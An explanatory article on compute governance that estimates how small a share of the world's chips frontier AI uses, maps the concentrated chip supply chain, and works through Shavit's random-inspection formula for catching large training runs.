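# Governing AI by monitoring or redirecting a small share of the world's computing power

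## What is the argument for governing AI through a small share of computers?

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means computing power, measured in operations performed or chips available. Governments already practise simple forms of compute governance. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. This figure is a threshold, the amount of compute above which a rule applies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews both policies.

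One argument is that the chips that matter for advanced AI are in a small share of the world's computers. A government, or several acting together, could therefore monitor those chips or assign part of their capacity to chosen uses, and leave phones and laptops alone. On this view, the task would stay manageable even as the world builds far more computing power.

### Chips, training and inference

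Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer combines with an input, such as a question or an image, to produce an output. The computer does this almost entirely by multiplying and adding. AI chips are data-centre processors that do enormous numbers of these calculations in parallel. They descend from graphics processors, which researchers began using to train neural networks around 2010–2012. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) puts the price of Nvidia's H100, a well-known AI chip, at $40,000.

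Developers make a model by training it. A computer runs the model on data, measures how far the output falls from the target, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. A training run is the whole computation that produces or substantially changes a model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do work. A single answer takes a minute fraction of the computation used in training, and one copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). But popular models serve millions of people, so inference makes up most AI computing. Amazon's cloud division estimated its share at 90 per cent in 2021. Many AI chips can be used for either training or inference.

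A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Sastry and colleagues give the H100 chip a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second and assume that a real run gets 30 per cent of that. They take the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On those figures, one H100 would need more than 2,000 years to complete the run, and 25,000 would need about a month.

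Chips differ in speed, so analysts often express a mixed stock of them in H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The unit measures only speed, not memory or the links between chips, which both matter a good deal for training.

### Why chips rather than data or algorithms

AI development needs skilled people and three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Inspectors can detect it, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a large power supply. Suppliers and governments can withhold it, because chips are physical objects that their holder can unplug, and operations used by one person are unavailable to anyone else. Regulators can also count chips and add up their capacity, because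 their speed and memory are measurable. Finally, few firms make chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Data and algorithms are much harder to control than computing hardware. Once somebody publishes a dataset or a method, anybody can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Trained models are also hard to control, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. The table shows how Sastry and colleagues rate each input and the finished model.

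| | Detectable | Excludable (others can withhold it) | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The paper's ratings are judgements, not measurements, and the high rating for detectability is limited in scope. A satellite picture can show that a data centre exists, but not which models run inside or whether the building is used for AI at all.

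### The argument in five premises

Laid out step by step, the argument runs:

1. The AI work of most concern needs a great deal of specialised compute.
2. The chips for it are a small share of all computers.
3. Checking a sample of those chips can expose large violations.
4. Growth in total computing capacity does not undo premises 1 to 3.
5. Governments and companies can build institutions able to do this.

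If all five hold, governments can steer the most concerning AI work by watching or assigning a small share of the world's computers, and can keep doing so as capacity grows.

Defenders of premise 1 use "of most concern" to mean frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Developers paid for the increase because a model's error on its training task falls smoothly and fairly predictably as compute, model size and data grow, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. The premise does not apply to narrow models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took under 10²³ FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of GPT-4's total, and Sastry and colleagues concede that compute rules cannot reliably reach a dangerous model of that size.

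Harm comes from using a model, but the same paper argues for acting on training because use is too hard to find. A stolen or published model can run on a few chips anywhere, whereas training it took thousands. Some harms also spread well beyond the place of use. If a model designs a new pathogen, the design can spread without the model, and a regulator who watches only the large or sensitive deployments may miss it.

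Premise 2 is about how many devices the rules would affect. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips made in 2022, and a far smaller share of all chips. They account for a larger share of computing power, though, because one AI chip does the work of many phone chips.

The idea behind premise 3 comes from ordinary auditing. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so an inspector who picks chips at random has a fair chance of picking one that took part, even if she checks only a small fraction of them. She needs a list of chips to pick from and some way to learn what a chip has computed, such as a cryptographically protected log that the owner cannot secretly rewrite. A violation on a handful of chips would probably go undetected, and the premise allows for that.

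Premise 4 concerns growth. Factories make more chips, chips get faster, and better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations, so any fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year. Sastry and colleagues reply that the frontier moves too. As long as larger training runs give better models, the most capable systems should still come from the few developers with the most compute. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the concern is the best model at a given time or any model above some fixed level of danger.

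Premise 5 is political, while the others are mostly technical. Somebody has to keep the list of chips, send inspectors, decide what counts as a violation and respond to violations. In an international scheme, rival states also have to accept the result.

Even a sound argument of this kind would show only what governments could do, not what they should do. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and other researchers behind the 2024 paper, warns that the same tools could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and adds that "some things are better ungoverned".

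### Two meanings of "diverting"

People who want to divert computing power to good ends use "divert" in nearly the opposite sense from people who worry about its diversion. They mean that a government, or a company under an agreement, assigns capacity to a chosen use such as safety research, with the knowledge of everyone concerned. "Redirecting" is a clearer word for this. For example, Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving some fraction of existing capacity for AI developers in poorer countries at a subsidised price.

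Covert diversion occurs when a company or state secretly moves chips out of known and permitted use, for example by smuggling them across a border or removing them from a declared data centre. "Diversion" has the same meaning in nuclear safeguards, where inspectors check that nobody has taken material from a civilian programme to make weapons.

Suppose a government redirects a tenth of a company's AI chips to safety research, and the company covertly diverts them to train a commercial model. Without some form of checking, nobody outside the company would know, so a redirecting scheme needs at least some monitoring to be of much use. The "small share" here also differs from the one in premise 2, because it is a share of the AI chips, which are themselves a small share of all computers.

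### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues describe three uses of compute policy. The first, visibility, means knowing who is developing and running advanced AI, and on what scale. Governments can get some of this knowledge from public information about data centres, and more by requiring cloud companies and developers to report large training runs. They would learn still more from a registry of which AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are, and from techniques for checking what a data centre computes without exposing its customers' secrets.

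Allocation means changing who gets compute and for what. Subsidised computing for university researchers is a mild form. The paper also discusses a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most of the leading chips and release them at a chosen pace. Another option it discusses is a joint international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics centre.

Enforcement means preventing or responding to breaches of a rule. A regulator could order a cloud company to cut off a customer who skipped a required safety audit. More speculative schemes would build the rule into the hardware. Chips could connect at full speed only to a limited number of others, stop or slow down when a licence expires, or start a very large run only after several parties have approved it. Sastry and colleagues present these hardware schemes as research directions, and stress that nobody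 has proved them feasible or robust.

Monitoring provides visibility directly, and it helps enforcement because a regulator cannot punish a breach it doesn't know about. Redirecting computing power is a form of allocation. Premise 3 applies mainly to monitoring, because random checks can show whether somebody has broken a rule, but they don't give anyone the authority to reassign a company's chips, and they don't establish which uses deserve them.

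### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

The 2024 paper has nineteen authors from universities, policy institutes and industry, who disagree widely about which of its measures would be desirable. Several worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI, and Heim and colleagues call suspicion about this healthy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists that does not state UN policy, repeats the four properties and adds that frontier AI requires large amounts of compute.

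The most ambitious version is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) that the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China regulate AI jointly and delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* calls this joint regime the plan's linchpin. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, argue that it is feasible because about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and verification might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new one. Alexander, who had a small part in the project, reports its estimate that a cheat using consumer devices would need 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a secret project using covertly diverted chips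 would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. All of these figures are estimates offered in support of the plan.

In 2023, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison doubted that AI was suited to arms control at all. They argued that nuclear weapons were physical objects that inspectors could count, while the main advances in AI happen in people's minds. Sastry and colleagues quote this passage, and their whole case is in a sense a reply that inspectors can count chips even if they can't count ideas.

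Ansari accepts the reasons for governing chips but doubts that the engineering is ready. He reviews twenty hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters on the chip and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. The European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to check them. Experts disagree widely about how soon that could change. The UN Scientific Advisory Board records estimates for hardware-based verification between states that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

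Another objection would apply even if the hardware worked perfectly. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, acknowledges that the plan covers in detail how to make all use of compute visible to governments, but objects that the plan gives the two governments no procedure for deciding anything once they can see it.

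## How small is the share that matters?

The claim that AI chips are a small share of all computers was originally based on the number of chips. Sastry and colleagues estimated that AI chips made up under 1 per cent of advanced chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips made that year. "All chips" includes the simple parts that run washing machines and car windows as well as the processors in phones. Both figures are now out of date, because companies have bought most of the world's AI chips since ChatGPT appeared late that year.

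Counting chips also gives a washing-machine controller the same weight as a $40,000 AI chip. The share's size depends on whether one measures it by chips, silicon, operations, money or electricity, and on whether it includes all AI chips or only the ones training a frontier model.

### The stock of AI chips

*AI Chip Sales*, a database from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates how many AI chips the largest designers have sold. Chip companies rarely disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI uses financial reports, analysts' estimates and news stories. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents based on its peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that AI developers use widely. Google's TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

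Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). New chips take weeks or months to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The total sold had tripled within the year, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old.

Growth in total capacity has slowed only a little. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year to mid-2026. About 12 million H100-equivalents had been sold by mid-2025, which implies about 31 million a year later. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

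The table starts with all chips and narrows to a single training run. Its rows use different dates and measures, so multiplying one share by the next would give a meaningless number.

| Group | Share | Measure and date |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips among all chips | About 1 in 400,000 | Number made, 2022 |
| AI chips among advanced chips | Under 1% | Number made, 2022 |
| AI chips within advanced chip production | 11–12% | Silicon wafers, 2025 |
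| Five frontier developers' chips among AI chips | About 38% (6.1 million of 16 million) | H100-equivalents running, end of 2025 |
| Large tracked data centres among AI chips | 26% (5.2 million of 20.2 million) | H100-equivalents, March 2026 |
| One of the largest sites among AI chips | 3–4% (0.7 million) | H100-equivalents, 2026 |
| One frontier training run among AI chips | About 1.6% (195,000 for 100 days) | H100-equivalents, mid-2025 |

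AI's share of advanced chip production depends heavily on whether it is measured in chips or in wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips. Sales of AI chips have risen sharply since 2022, but the later figure also counts wafers, and AI chips are so large that each wafer yields relatively few. If a wafer yielded either 60 AI chips or 500 phone processors, using 12 per cent of wafers for AI chips would produce less than 2 per cent of all the chips.

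The last row is based on the training run of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It is the largest run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. An H100 working at 30 per cent of its peak speed, the rate that Sastry and colleagues assume for GPT-4, performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. At that rate, the run would have needed about 195,000 H100s for 100 days, or 1.6 per cent of the stock sold by mid-2025. It would have used less than half a per cent of the stock's capacity over a whole year. The 100 days is an assumption, and a run half as long would need twice as many chips. Developers now keep most such figures private, so larger runs have probably taken place.

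The largest AI data centres are growing faster than the total stock of AI computing power. Epoch AI calculates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months, or more than tripled each year, since xAI's Colossus 1 opened in Memphis in 2024. That September, Colossus 1 had the computing power of about 100,000 H100 chips. The New Carlisle campus in Indiana, where Amazon houses chips for Anthropic, reached the equivalent of about 700,000 at a cost of $35 billion, and Colossus 2 has since overtaken it.

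### Few chips, much of the computing

Measured in raw operations per second, AI chips could make up a very large share of the world's computing power. An H100 peaks at about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so 20 million of them could perform 4 × 10²² per second. If five billion phones are in use, the average phone would have to perform 8 trillion operations per second to match them. The best recent phones can do several times that, but many older and cheaper ones fall far short. Phones also sit idle for most of the day, while companies that buy AI chips try to keep them busy.

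AI chips plausibly supply a large part of the arithmetic that the world's computers could do. This comparison favors them because it counts only the low-precision calculations they do best. It is a poor measure of capacity for tasks such as running a web browser or keeping a bank's records, which ordinary processors handle. Still, compute governance that affects only "a small fraction of computers" could affect a large share of the world's computing power.

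The share is similar when measured by money. Semiconductor Engineering reports that AI data centres consume about half of all semiconductors. It doesn't say how it measured this, but the figure is plausible only if it refers to the chips' value. It also includes memory, network switches and ordinary processors as well as AI chips. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

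AI's share of the world's electricity is smaller. In January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the demand of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. A data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips, because servers, networks and cooling need electricity too. The world's power stations generate roughly 3,500 gigawatts on average, so even 35 gigawatts would be 1 per cent of the total. An individual site is still easy to see on a local grid.

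Even among AI chips, the choice of measure changes which ones matter. H100-equivalents leave out memory and chip-to-chip links, which are important for running AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks in many steps), so Epoch AI built a separate index for this work. According to a Russian news report on the results, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for half of the world's peak AI computing power but 73 per cent of its capacity for running agents. A regulator worried mainly about agents could cover most of that capacity by tracking one family of chips from one company. However, the index is theoretical, and when Epoch AI tested it with the model Kimi K3, a leading Blackwell chip produced only about half the predicted output.

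### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google held about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Rules that applied to these five American companies would therefore cover most of the world's AI computing power. The owners of the rest are harder to identify, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the total to "Other".

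The owners are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, which own computers and sell access to them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five leading developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
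| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

Together that is about 6 million, or less than half of the AI chips then running. The rest served smaller developers, image and audio models, biology, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, especially at Meta and Google. Outside analysts thought Meta split its AI chips about evenly between frontier AI and these recommendation systems in mid-2025. A rule covering every AI chip would therefore cover much ordinary business unrelated to frontier models.

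Final training runs use only part of the developers' share. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly equally between serving users and research, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. An inspector interested only in the largest runs is therefore looking for a small part of the leading developers' computing.

But the developers' share is rising. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the AI computing power running at the end of 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two developers start with 20 per cent and their share grows by about a third each year, reaching 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Frontier AI would then be easier to find, because two companies would use most of the chips, but it would no longer be a small share of AI computing.

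It is less clear how many buildings the chips are in. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres. Epoch AI finds large sites through satellite pictures and building permits. According to its analysis *Largest AI Data Center*, the sites it has found held 26 per cent of the world's AI computing power in March 2026. Both figures can be right, because Epoch AI may not have found every large data centre. If so, governments could in principle declare far more of this computing power than an outsider can currently locate.

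### A supply chain with few suppliers

New AI chips pass through a small number of companies before they reach a data centre. Making the chips requires lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Both memory and processor factories need them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) mentions reports that customers have offered to pay for the machines that the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix would need to expand.

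Fabrication turns blank wafers into finished circuits. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity for advanced chips. Semiconductor Engineering puts TSMC's share of the logic chips in AI data centres, which do the calculating, at essentially 100 per cent, but the true share must be lower because China makes some of its own. Most of TSMC's advanced wafers go into phones, personal computers and other products. The four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took only 11 or 12 per cent of the world's supply of such wafers in 2025.

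An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make it, and the same four designers bought over 90 per cent of the supply by value in 2025. By the end of that year, memory made up about two-thirds of the designers' spending on components. All three makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

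Packaging joins the processor and its memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Leading AI chips rely on a TSMC process called CoWoS for this. One of the institute's estimates is that the four designers took more than 90 per cent of CoWoS capacity in 2025. Another is that they took nearly all of it early in the year and 80 to 85 per cent after TSMC expanded. Capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, to between 65,000 and 75,000 wafers a month.

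Memory and packaging are therefore better places than fabrication to count AI chips, because nearly everything that passes through those two steps becomes an AI chip. At TSMC's wafer lines, an inspector would have to pick out the one advanced wafer in eight or nine that is meant for AI. Packaging also happens about eight weeks before a chip ships, so a count there would give governments some notice of how capacity is changing.

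Chip design is concentrated too, though less so. Nvidia accounted for 65.5 per cent of the computing power that the main designers sold in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google had about 22 per cent, AMD and Amazon about 5 per cent each, and China's Huawei 3 per cent. Google is catching up. Its manufacturing partner Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

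This gives leverage to a few governments, chiefly those of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A scheme that relied on the supply chain would need most of them to take part. It would reach new chips more easily than those already sold, but the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, so chips sold in the previous twelve months make up about 60 per cent of the total.

### China's own production

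China is building a supply chain that those governments do not control. In 2025 Huawei's Ascend chips overtook Nvidia's chips as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least by their specified speed. A pause in official exports of Nvidia's H20 chip helped.

Huawei's output is still small by world standards. It sold about 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, by Voronoi's figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Memory is the main obstacle. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls cut off that supply. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity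 of Colossus 2.

China's share of the world's stock also depends on what one counts. Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, just over 5 per cent of the total, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates about 2.8 million, but describes that figure as reliable only to within a factor of ten. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that draws on Epoch AI's trade data, reports that China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips between 2022 and mid-2026 but less than 10 per cent of their computing power. A registry would therefore have to list about twice as many chips in China as elsewhere to cover the same amount of computing power.

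A small share of world output can still be enough for a frontier training run. At its late-2025 production rate, Huawei would need four or five months to make chips with the combined rated speed of the 195,000 H100s in the Grok 4 calculation. Matching their actual performance would take longer, because rated speed overstates what a chip achieves in use and linking so many chips is difficult. But a system that counted chips only through TSMC, the three memory makers and Nvidia could miss all of this production. Finding those chips would require either China's cooperation or some other method.

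## How many chips must be inspected to catch a large training run?

Grok 4's training run would have occupied about 1.6 per cent of the world's AI chips in mid-2025. An inspector who picks one chip at random will probably miss the run, but if she picks 300, the chance of missing it falls below 1 per cent. This calculation supports premise 3, but it does not show what she should look for on a chip or how she would recognise it.

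Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes an answer to both questions. Chinchilla is a language model DeepMind trained in 2022. His design is for governments overseeing companies at home and for states checking each other under an agreement. In both cases, he assumes the chips' owner would break the rule if it could still appear to comply.

### What the chips record and what the owner keeps

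A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights across several chips. The weights change at every training step. In Shavit's design, each chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) interrupts the work at random moments and copies the weights in memory. The timing is random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand. The owner stores the copy, and the chip or a server that the inspectors trust keeps a hash of it, a short code computed from the data. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, so the model stays secret. If the owner later produces the copy, a computer can recompute the hash and check whether it matches.

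The hash serves as a fingerprint of the training run. One piece of a model contains millions or billions of numbers, and a different run is very unlikely to produce the same ones. The owner has to account for each hash with what Shavit calls a training transcript: the settings, the data in the order it was used, and full copies of the weights saved during training. A cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection tests the transcript by recomputing short stretches of it. The cluster can then work out how much compute and what kind of data the run used and how well the model performs, and report only whether the run followed the rules.

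Owners submit hashed records for all their monitored chips, and inspections check that those records are accurate. Inspectors choose chips at random from a list and either inspect them on site or have the servers brought to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number to confirm that the owner has not secretly sold it, read the fingerprints, and look for physical tampering. A state with physical access to a chip could probably defeat its electronic protections, but most ways of doing so visibly damage the chip.

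### The formula

Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips, s, that inspectors must examine in each monitoring period. With h as shorthand for the chance that one randomly chosen chip incriminates the owner, it reads:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − h)] × (Tₘ / T), where h = [H / (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

| Symbol | Meaning | Shavit's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
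| H | Threshold above which the rule applies, in FLOP | Varies |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ for an H100 |
| C | Number of chips in the stock | 1,000 to 10 million |
| T | Length of the run, in days | Cancels out, as shown below |
| Tₘ | Length of the monitoring period, in days | 30 |
| f | Average number of fingerprints per chip per day | 0.1 |

A run of H operations over T days needs at least H / (aT) chips, so a random chip has a chance of H / (aTC) of having taken part. For an inspection to catch the run, the chip must also have logged a fingerprint. If a chip logs one every ten days on average, at random times, the chance that it logs none in 30 days is e⁻³, or 5 per cent. Multiplying H / (aTC) by the 95 per cent chance that it logs at least one gives h.

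The chance that a single inspection finds nothing is 1 − h. If a run lasts T / Tₘ monitoring periods, with s inspections in each, the chance that every inspection finds nothing is (1 − h) raised to the power sT / Tₘ. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives the equation.

The formula becomes much simpler when the run uses a small share of the chips, because ln(1 − h) is then very close to −h. T cancels, which leaves:

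s ≈ [−ln(1 − p) / (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))] × (a × C × Tₘ / H)

The product aCTₘ is everything the stock could compute in one monitoring period. Let x be the run's share of that output, H / (aCTₘ). With Shavit's values the first bracket is 2.30 divided by 0.95, so:

s ≈ 2.42 / x

Catching a run equal to 1 per cent of the stock's monthly output takes about 242 inspections a month, and catching one equal to 0.1 per cent takes about 2,420. The approximation slightly overstates the number of inspections needed.

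The number of chips in the stock matters only through x. Opinion polls work in a similar way: a pollster looking for at least one supporter of a small party needs to know how common its supporters are, but hardly needs to know the size of the country. Shavit's own table, which assumes chips as fast as an H100, illustrates this. It gives the inspections needed per year:

| Training run | FLOP | Stock of 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
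|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T (projected) | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | – | – | 58 |

The projected models follow Chinchilla's training recipe with 280 billion, 1 trillion and 10 trillion weights. A dash marks a stock too small to finish the run within a year. Along each row, a stock a hundred times larger needs about a hundred times as many inspections, because the run's share of the stock's computing power is a hundred times smaller. The 1-trillion-weight run in a stock of 100,000 chips and the 10-trillion-weight run in a stock of 10 million need almost the same number of inspections, 60 and 58, because each run uses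 about half of what its stock can compute in 30 days.

The 90 per cent target is a choice, and raising it to 99 per cent would only require doubling the inspections, since each additional 2.42 / x inspections a month cuts the chance of escape tenfold. Logging fingerprints less often could require a larger increase. If chips logged one every 100 days, only 26 per cent of them would have one after 30 days, and the 2.42 would rise to 8.9. Logging more often could slow training, because the other chips in a run may have to wait while one of them makes its copy.

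An owner could try to hide a run by changing how many chips it uses and for how long. Using fewer chips for longer makes them harder to find in any one round of inspections but gives inspectors more rounds. Shavit calculates that even making a run a hundred times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, because the run leaves the same number of fingerprints on average, spread over more chips.

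Splitting a run between several companies is a better way to evade detection, at least when inspectors audit one company at a time, because each company contributes only a small share of its chips. A government could force its companies to do this. Shavit proposes that an international body sample chips from the whole world's stock as if it had a single owner.

### Shavit's example, and a current one

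Shavit's worked example therefore uses a world stock. He assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a stock could perform 7.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 30 days, so the run's share is 0.013 per cent. That requires about 19,000 inspections a month, or 232,000 a year. (The 232,000 comes from the 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in his table, and exactly 10²⁵ would give 229,000.)

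He supposes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, especially if owners brought them to a central place. At that rate, the scheme would need 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear safeguards inspections, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The stock that Shavit imagined now exists. His 10 million fast chips equal 30 million H100s, close to the 31 million that Epoch AI's figures imply for mid-2026. Grok 4's run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was fifty times the size of the one in his example. The calculation with these figures goes:

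- At Shavit's speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, one H100 performs 10¹⁵ × 86,400 × 30 = 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days.
- The stock performs 31 million times as much, or 8.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP.
- The run's share is 5 × 10²⁶ / 8.0 × 10²⁸ = 0.62 per cent.
- Catching it takes 2.42 / 0.0062, or about 390 inspections a month. That is 4,700 a year, which is work for five inspectors.

However, H is the threshold in the rule, and Shavit's 90 per cent applies only to runs of at least 2H. An owner who stopped after H operations would have broken no rule, so only a fingerprint from the part of the run beyond H is evidence of a violation. A run that barely exceeds the threshold leaves almost no such fingerprints. To be 90 per cent sure of catching a run the size of Grok 4's, inspectors would have to set H at half that size, which would double their work.

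| Threshold H | Share of monthly output | Inspections a month | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 0.62% | 390 | 4,700 | 5 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (half of Grok 4) | 0.31% | 780 | 9,500 | 10 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU's threshold) | 0.012% | 19,500 | 237,000 | 237 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.0012% | 195,000 | 2.4 million | 2,400 |

So a handful of inspectors could look for the largest known runs, while a threshold at the EU's level would require an inspectorate about the size of the IAEA's. Inspecting for small runs is impractical, because at 10²³ FLOP, more than AlphaFold 2 needed, the formula gives about 24 million inspections a year.

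These figures could be off by a factor of a few in either direction. Epoch AI's sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of roughly 1.5, and the number of inspections rises or falls with the stock of chips. Shavit assumes that a cheat runs each chip at full capacity. At a more realistic 30 per cent, a run would take over three times as much chip time, and the 390 inspections would fall to about 120. But an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers Shavit assumes, so catching a run done in 8-bit would take twice as many inspections.

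The formula also assumes that all chips are equally fast, but real stocks include faster and slower chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips made up about 32 per cent of the AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2024 but 60 per cent of the computing power. If an inspector were equally likely to select any chip sold that quarter, she would need almost twice as many inspections as the formula gives to catch a run on those Nvidia chips. She could correct for this by selecting chips in proportion to their speed.

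The number of inspectors doesn't account for the work of checking transcripts. An inspected chip would hold an average of three fingerprints from the past month, so 390 inspections would produce nearly 1,200. The owner would need a transcript for every fingerprint that came from training, even from a small run, because nobody can tell the size of a run from a single piece of its weights. Shavit expects the costs of storing and checking transcripts to grow with the owner's total compute, and advises companies to hold trial inspections to find out how much the physical inspections would cost.

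### What has to be true for the numbers to hold

The random draw requires a complete list of chips. If half of the chips in a run are missing from the list, the same number of inspections catches the run only 68 per cent of the time, and if all are missing, the inspections never catch it. Shavit proposes counting chips as they leave the factory and recording every change of owner. He warned in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, some of which governments might be unable to find. Epoch AI's sales database gives estimated totals but does not list individual chips or their locations.

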